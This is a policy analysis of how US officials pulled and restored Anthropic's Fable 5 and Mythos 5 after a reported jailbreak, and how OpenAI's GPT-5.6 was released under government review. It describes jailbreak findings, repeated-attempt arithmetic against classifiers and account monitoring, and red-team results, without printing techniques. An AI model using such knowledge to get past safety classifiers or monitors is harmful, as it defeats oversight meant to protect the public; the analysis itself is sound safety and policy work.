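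Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days. They found a way past the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

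Accounts of 12 June differ. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, said that the government warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or pull the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details beyond a "national security threat". In both accounts, Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and left the model running.

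At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, whether in the United States or abroad. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), when Amodei told Lutnick that the order effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

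### The legal basis

The government did not publish the order, so lawyers at first had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. Bloomberg published a copy of the letter on 16 June, which confirmed this.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

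Neither ground fits the order well. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as exempt from export controls if the user receives no technology or source code. People who send Fable 5 questions never see its weights or code. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, or training another model on its answers. But the export rules on release to foreigners exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The military intelligence regulation also concerns particular countries, while the order covered every foreign national. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

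Neither ground, as the lawyers describe it, includes a test of safeguards, which is the larger difficulty for a regulator assessing risk. "Unacceptable risk" is a standard, but the letter did not explain how much risk was too much, which military uses the models made possible, or what Anthropic would have to change. Commerce also skipped the interagency review that normally precedes a licensing decision. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no such review was necessary.

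### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days of the order. In a 26 June letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), but Fable 5 stayed offline.

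The government therefore restored Mythos 5, the less guarded version, first. This is understandable because Mythos 5 is protected mainly by limits on who can use it, and a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards does little to weaken those limits.

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company promised to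 give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for testing.

These commitments concern cooperation, and none requires the safeguards to reach a specific level of performance. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. He did not say what standard the government had used to approve the model.

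### The government's own evidence

No agency has published test results that support the order. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. At the July hearing, Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread. When asked whether his bureau had done that analysis itself, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

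A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, so the tests may have come before or after the order. The same official said that CAISI and the National Security Agency found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Government testers therefore made their own assessment, at least during the negotiations.

Anthropic's account of CAISI's view is much more favourable. The company says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards even though the government had found them unacceptable on 12 June. CAISI may have considered the system strong overall and still wanted this gap closed. But one account comes from an anonymous official and the other from Anthropic, and CAISI has not published its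 own.

Officials were also worried about who had access to Mythos, a concern that no test of Fable 5's safeguards could settle. The White House suspected that a Chinese group had gained access, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

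Unlike the jailbreak, this second worry explains why the order refers to foreign military intelligence and why it includes Mythos 5, whose users had no need to break Fable 5's safeguards. The Amazon report was probably the trigger for the order and only part of the reason for it.

### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic's defence depends on how Fable 5's classifiers decide what to block. Many cybersecurity tasks are useful to both attackers and defenders, so the company sorts requests into four categories, which it published shortly after Fable 5 returned.

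| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
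| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow |

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. If a classifier slightly misjudges a dangerous request, or a user disguises one a little, the request will probably still fall inside the margin and be blocked. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

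A classifier with a wider margin also blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send a million coding requests, of which 100 are malicious. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 95 of the malicious requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 malicious requests and 2% of the harmless ones, or about 20,000. The wide margin therefore stops four more malicious requests but blocks about 15,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what those four requests could have done, which the classifier's accuracy figures don't measure.

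Anthropic has not given comparable figures for Fable 5, but users noticed the effect at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says its filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gives "What is protein?" as an example of a blocked question. Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead, so the usual loss is a weaker answer. To end the suspension, Anthropic added a classifier that flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a later update that made the biology classifier trigger on far fewer harmless questions.

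### Whether one bypass discredits the safeguards

Officials did not publicly set out the government's full reasoning, but their comments to reporters amount to this argument. Mythos-level hacking ability is dangerous in the wrong hands, and Fable 5 has that ability, so only its safeguards make it fit for the public. Amazon's researchers got past those safeguards, so they are unreliable, and the public should not have the model until Anthropic fixes them.

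Anthropic accepts most of this. It describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a test (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, KIRO 7). That is evidence of the model's underlying capability and explains why officials were nervous, but it is not evidence of whether Fable 5's safeguards work. Anthropic doesn't deny that Amazon's researchers bypassed those safeguards, but it disputes that one bypass shows they are unreliable.

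Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much dangerous behaviour they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets a request through that the classifiers would have blocked only because of their safety margin. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. Anthropic considered the Amazon finding minor because the safety margin had worked as intended and nobody had unlocked the dangerous behaviour it guards against.

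Anthropic calls the whole finding routine defensive work, but in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's published categories place exploit development under high-risk dual use, outside the margin, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A simple demonstration can help a defender confirm that a flaw is real. Whether this code counts as routine defensive work depends on how dangerous it was, which cannot be determined from the category alone.

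A narrow bypass is weaker evidence of wider ones if testers often find narrow bypasses in strong safeguards too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator sees a 20% chance that a model's safeguards are weak enough for a universal jailbreak, and that testers find a narrow bypass in weak safeguards within the first week 95% of the time. If they would also find one in strong safeguards 80% of the time, finding one raises the regulator's estimate only to about 23%. If they would do so just 20% of the time, the estimate rises to about 54%.

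The first case is closer to what specialists believe. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington research group, treats jailbreaks as a fundamental weakness of machine learning. It notes that in January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences withstood 1,700 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak, but testers still found narrow ones. On that view, the Amazon report was unsurprising and was weak evidence of anything broader.

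A narrow bypass can still matter as a starting point. Government testers turned a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's earlier safeguards into a universal one. CNAS also cites Fable 5's model card, the technical document Anthropic publishes with a model, which reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic maintains that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably counts AISI's as narrower. Even so, AISI's speed makes "thousands of hours" without a universal jailbreak less reassuring.

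The Amazon report therefore gave the government a good reason to find out urgently whether anyone could widen the bypass, but a much weaker reason to withdraw the model before knowing the answer. Officials could argue that a universal jailbreak of a Mythos-level model would be so damaging that even a small chance of one was too high, but that argument would also have applied on 9 June. By then the government had helped test the safeguards and, according to a source close to Anthropic, had raised no objection to the launch.

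According to press accounts in mid-June, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That was a slight overstatement, because an administration official told Axios that the government's concern began at the level of Mythos and that other companies' models fell below it. But the same standard would also apply to other developers as they reached that level. In the end the government accepted much more modest safeguards, including a classifier trained to block the technique in the Amazon report.

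### What other models could already do

Anthropic's main reply was about marginal risk. It gave other models the same task and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could produce the same exploit demonstration. In its 12 June statement, it also said that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

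If an attacker could already get the same output elsewhere, the model adds nothing to their chance of success, so its marginal risk is zero no matter how many people get past the safeguards.

The factual part of this reply has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report when Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings. She said the researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need from AI. Virginia Business' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026) reported that more than 50 cybersecurity leaders had signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. They too argued that other leading models had the same issue. Nobody has published a test that contradicts Anthropic's results.

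The results concern the flaws that Amazon's researchers happened to find. A flaw that weak models can find is easy, so a strong model's success with it reveals little about how that model would do with a harder one. Anthropic allows some searches for easy flaws and tries to block searches for flaws that only its best model can find, but a classifier that reads a request cannot always predict how hard the flaw will be to find. A useful experiment would apply the same technique to software with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique did not expose any unique Mythos-level capabilities, but its announcement describes only the comparison on the flaws in the report.

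So the outputs in the Amazon report posed almost no marginal risk. The technique's marginal risk was probably low too, based on outside experts' assessments, but Anthropic's comparison does not establish that.

Officials were not persuaded by Anthropic's comparison of what the models had produced, partly because they were comparing underlying capability. The official who told Axios that other models were no threat was judging them on that basis, and Mythos was more capable than the rest. Both comparisons can be correct. Anthropic's is more relevant to a regulator concerned with what a bypass has already released, and the government's to one who fears what the next bypass might release.

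Anthropic also said its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use. Every release in a series could meet that standard while the total risk grew, as in the earlier example of four open-weight models.

### What "over 99%" means

Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The figure is easy to misread, because an attacker can try more than once. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

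1 − 0.99^*n*

If a safeguard blocks 99% of requests and each try is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At a block rate of 99.9%, the chance would be about 10%. A safeguard that stops 99% of requests might therefore stop only 37% of attackers if they all try 100 times. A developer who assumed that 1% of malicious users get past the safeguards would then understate the risk by a factor of 63.

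Real attempts are not independent, so the 63% figure is only a reference point. A classifier that blocks a request once will probably block it again, along with small variations on it, so an attacker who keeps repeating a failed attempt has much less than a 63% chance. A skilled attacker learns from each failure and changes the approach, which can raise the chance well above 63%.

Monitoring limits how many tries an attacker gets. If Anthropic bans an account after five blocked attempts, the chance of success on one account, still assuming independence, is about 5%. To make 100 tries, the attacker needs 20 accounts, which takes time and money and leaves evidence. If Anthropic can link the accounts, it can stop the attacker much sooner. The company also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks after they happen. This can expose a successful attacker and help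 Anthropic fix the weakness, but it cannot take back an answer the attacker has received.

Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. If so, the harmful share is smaller than 1%. The company has not said how many attempts the figure is based on or how much the testers varied them. The figure also covers only one known technique, so it gives no estimate for unreported ones.

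### A proposed scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the bypass was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

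An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the assessor judges | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the output takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools already provide it, or only an expert could pick out the useful answers | It speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many tasks |
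| Ease of weaponization | How much effort separates the technique from a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

The scores add up to an initial level, which assessors may then raise but never lower. They might raise it if the technique has exposed a severe and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. The rule prevents a developer from lowering an inconvenient score later, but not from giving low scores in the first place.

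If a jailbreak scores zero on the first axis, capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would be rated CJS-0. An official who thought the technique might also work on harder flaws would score the gain above zero and go on to the other three axes. The scale would have made clear that the two sides disagreed about capability gain, but it would not have settled which side was right.

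Anthropic illustrates the role of the baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the gain would be zero and the severity level lower, because the baseline has moved and every scanner now detects the flaw.

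Giving a zero for rediscovering a famous flaw makes sense for judging the harm from a particular output, since nobody gains much from the rediscovery, but it works less well for judging a model. A model that can find Log4Shell through its own analysis might also find the next flaw of that kind, while another model might only remember Log4Shell from its training data. Both would get a zero, and an assessor would have to test them on unknown flaws to tell them apart.

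Much of the scoring is subjective. Assessors must decide which tools count as already available, how much help "significantly accelerates" an expert, and when two attacks are different enough to count as separate tasks. They must also guess how soon others will discover a technique that only one team knows. The draft sets no level at which a developer should withdraw a model or a government should step in. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

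CNAS proposed a rival scheme four days before the controls ended. Like Anthropic's draft, it has four axes: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how widely the method could spread, and whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks the model carries out on its own. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for the last of these, which matters because a model that can be misused for a whole network attack poses a different problem from one that answers a single question. CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and assess its severity. This would take the scoring away from the company whose product is at stake, and it would have supplied the comparison that Anthropic had to run itself in June.

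### What version 5.2 kept

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, again as two forms of one model. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes Fable as generally available, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In June, Anthropic had given the less guarded model only to partners in defensive cybersecurity, so it now has to vet biomedical applicants as well.

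## GPT-5.6: a government-approved access list and an unpublished US standard

The US government already had a plan to review advanced models before release when it forced Anthropic's two models offline on 12 June 2026. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review process. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before that deadline, so officials and the company improvised. At first only about 20 companies could use the model, and the government had seen the list of those companies.

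### What the executive order provides

The frontier-model section of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers only cyber capability. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking ability and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

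The same agencies had to design a framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. A developer who followed the order would therefore give access first to the government, then to trusted partners, and then to the public, but the order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage and no condition for ending it.

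The final text of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. The clause limits what agencies can do under the order but doesn't remove their powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue to hold officials to the 30-day limit.

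### The request and the list

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve customers individually. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a limited preview of three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

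OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) that it was limiting the preview at the government's request to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, add OpenAI's description of the procedure, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. They and Axios report that the government approved the customers, which goes further than OpenAI's wording. OpenAI did not name the companies. The White House said only that it was continuing to work with AI developers on the challenges of scaling the technology, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

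The government's reasons come from unnamed sources. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites one who said the request came from two White House offices, that of the National Cyber Director and the one responsible for science and technology policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. A source also said that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. If so, the model's capability prompted the request, and officials had yet to be satisfied about its safeguards. The source did not say what "adequate" meant.

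OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. No law required it to limit the launch, but the government had just shown that it could act against a competitor, and Fable 5 was still offline.

### What a preview can reveal

Limiting GPT-5.6 to about 20 known companies reduced the risk before anyone knew how well its safeguards would work, because few malicious users could reach the model. OpenAI also kept its blocking systems running during the preview and continued testing them.

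One stated purpose of the preview was to test whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. A small group of customers can test this well. In a hypothetical example, if 20 companies each gave 500 employees access, and each employee sent 20 requests a day for 13 days, they would send 2.6 million requests. If the safeguards wrongly blocked one harmless request in 1,000, OpenAI would see about 2,600 mistakes, more than enough to measure the rate and study the causes.

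The same preview would provide very little evidence about attackers. If one in 10,000 members of the public is a capable attacker, a random group of 10,000 people would contain about one, and a group of employees at approved companies would probably contain none. The preview would therefore probably end without a successful attack, whether the safeguards were strong or weak.

Even the preview's measure of wrongly blocked requests may not apply to the public release. Preview customers used GPT-5.6 through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The public release added ChatGPT, where students and hobbyists ask different questions from corporate engineers.

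Evidence about attackers had to come from red-teamers. Four private red-teaming organisations had been testing the safeguards since 3 June, and human testing continued during the preview. The access list gave the testers more time while few people could use the model. OpenAI objected that the list also kept the model from defenders who needed it.

### Clearance in July

On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's broad launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CAISI had run additional tests, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. The source did not say what CAISI had measured or found. Reuters repeated the news in *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

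A White House official, whom Axios did not name, rejected the description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. OpenAI announced its launch date late the same day and released all three versions on 9 July. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the company widened the preview globally just before that.

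Both accounts can be true, since the law required no permission and OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied anyway. But if the government made no decision, as the official's account implies, it has no reasons to give and nobody has anything to appeal. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan had objected to the preview in similar terms: "No law. No process. No oversight." In Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), her colleague Josh Gottheimer complained of "far too much confusion" about the vetting. Altman called it a "very productive process" and said there would be things to improve next time.

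### The evidence at launch

OpenAI published much more about the model than the government did. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three versions High for cyber capability, one level below Critical in the company's own framework. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

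To rule out Critical, OpenAI gave Sol large amounts of computing time to attack widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Over several days, Sol found credible flaws and built some components of an exploit, but not a complete working one. The AI security company Irregular tested Sol on 197 challenges involving current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, including some that involved serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but none of the nine hardest. The UK's AISI tested Sol on "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network from the Kimi K3 assessment. Sol completed the whole attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5.

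These results support a rating below Critical, although a better-equipped attacker might get further. OpenAI says one reason for the phased release is that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools.

The safeguard results are less reassuring. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and 0% after further fixes, though the 0% figure covers only that one known attack. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases.

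AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some worked for long autonomous tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts, which real attackers could not. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

Less than a month earlier, the government had stopped the release of Fable 5 after a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. The government may have had good reasons to treat GPT-5.6 differently. Roytburg and Nolan report that Sol appeared to lag slightly behind Mythos 5, so bypassing its safeguards might have done less harm. Officials may also have concluded since then that no developer could promise unbreakable safeguards. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether either consideration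 influenced the decision.

### One capability rating, three releases

OpenAI had already rated all three versions of GPT-5.6 High in the system card for the June preview, so the capability rating cannot explain why the model became safe to release to everyone on 9 July. In August the company added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for advanced security work. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, reports that the new model completed 95% of advanced cyber requests in OpenAI's tests, far more than standard Sol, and was also rated High.

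| Release | Who could use it | Safeguards on cyber requests | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | About 20 companies at first | Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring, plus the limited list | High |
| GPT-5.6 public release, 9 July | The public | Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring | High |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | Vetted defenders doing authorised tests | Far fewer refusals, with vetting of users | High |

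The order's "covered frontier model" threshold has the same limitation. Suppose two models get the same score on the classified benchmark, but a skilled team needs three hours to find a universal jailbreak for one and three months for the other. The threshold treats them the same, although the public could get dangerous help much more easily from the first. To decide on a public release, officials would also need a measure of how well the safeguards hold up and a minimum level for it, and the order provides for neither. AISI's "within hours" result is one such measurement, but nobody outside the process knows whether the US government has a figure to compare it with.

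### The August framework

In early July the Center for AI Safety cited a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic way to approve models and might publish it within days. CAISI and the NSA were to play a central role in setting and monitoring the standards.

The White House went through the framework with AI companies at a staff-level meeting on 4 August, three days after the order's deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended. Three unnamed sources told Axios that the framework would not be made public and that only companies in the process would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Axios describes the framework as recently completed, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, calls it a draft and says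 it was unclear whether it was final.

Outsiders know of the contents mostly from the order. Axios expected rules on the government's early access, covering confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could. At the meetings, officials and companies also discussed open-source models. In early September, Altman again described the government's review as a "productive process", this time for OpenAI's next model, Astra. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) still called that review voluntary.

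### Whether the standard should be secret

The White House declined to explain its decision to Axios. Forlini could not determine whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside experts, or something else. The case for secrecy therefore has to rely on the order, which classifies the benchmarking process, and on what researchers say about tests in general.

The strongest argument for secrecy is that developers could train on the test questions if they saw them, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue. A second argument, which fits the order's use of classification, is that a detailed cyber test could guide attackers. The tasks might reveal which systems officials consider vulnerable, and the scores would show which models are best at attacking them.

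Both arguments apply to the test questions and detailed results. They are much weaker reasons to hide the rest of the framework, such as how officials choose trusted partners, how long each stage lasts and how strong the safeguards must be. Publishing those rules would do little to help an attacker. Keeping them secret also does little to stop developers from gaming them, because participating developers receive them.

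Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate the world's most important technology. In June, before the framework existed, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to gain approval. He argued that officials would therefore answer "no" every time until they had a standard.

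GPT-5.6 went public within two weeks, contrary to Ball's prediction that the refusals would last. Officials may have settled on a private standard or judged this one model acceptable without a general rule, and outsiders can't tell which. The August framework weakens Ball's objection for the companies that have read it, but a start-up outside the process still can't know what officials will expect of its first frontier model.

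Other critics are more concerned about fairness. Roytburg and Nolan report the worry that a system without published criteria or a way to appeal lets the government favour some companies over others. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had described the government's approach as "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". There is no public evidence that officials favoured OpenAI over Anthropic, but outsiders can't check without knowing the standard and how officials applied it to each model. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) points to a TechCrunch article that raised this problem on the day of the public launch.

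The government could keep the test classified but publish the rules for using its results and briefly explain its reasons after each review. That would meet most of the critics' demands and reveal little of the information that secrecy protects.

### Proposals for a statute

OpenAI's proposal to Congress, published in early June, would make testing compulsory. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces it with a commentary on each provision. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the resulting risk of the deployed system. This is a better basis for a release decision than a capability threshold alone. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the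 findings and its response to them.

CAISI would also have a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at a time, each evaluation takes four weeks, and the deadline is 30 days. If five developers submit models in the same week, three of those models could be released untested. Khan notes that the requirement is weakest when CAISI has the least capacity, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of automatically allowing the release.

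CAISI's budget makes this a practical problem. In July Axios reported that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million and cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it needed $84 million a year to carry out the administration's AI plan. Khan reads the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, as implying a budget of about $100 million a year. Even with that budget, CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for a small number of experts.

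Khan accepts that publicity and liability may be enough to keep companies in check for most risks. They are weak protection against a catastrophe, because a lawsuit afterwards cannot undo the harm. OpenAI responds that no single official should be able to block a company from releasing its product. Khan grants that this is a legitimate aim but argues that removing the only power to block a release reduces safety.

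Anthropic published a rival proposal eight days after OpenAI's. It models testing on the Federal Aviation Administration and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. If OpenAI's proposal had applied to GPT-5.6, a finding like AISI's would have been made public and the launch could have proceeded, whereas Anthropic's would have required officials to decide whether a model that experts can jailbreak within hours passes.

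A regulator with the power to block a release still needs a criterion for that decision. In its text, OpenAI asks companies to explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed". Khan points out that the text never defines the "severe risk" on which several of its provisions depend. It also leaves CAISI to develop some of the missing measurements with the companies it would test. Khan worries more that Congress could replace state laws on frontier safety with federal law, as OpenAI wants, long before CAISI has working tests. Developers would then have neither state rules nor functioning federal ones to follow.

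A statute would still be better than the June arrangement in one way, because binding federal rules normally require public consultation and a reasoned basis for each change, as Khan notes. Officials would then have to state what they expect of a developer before reviewing its model, and a developer that disagreed could challenge them in court.

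## GPT-6 Astra: released after crossing its developer's highest risk threshold

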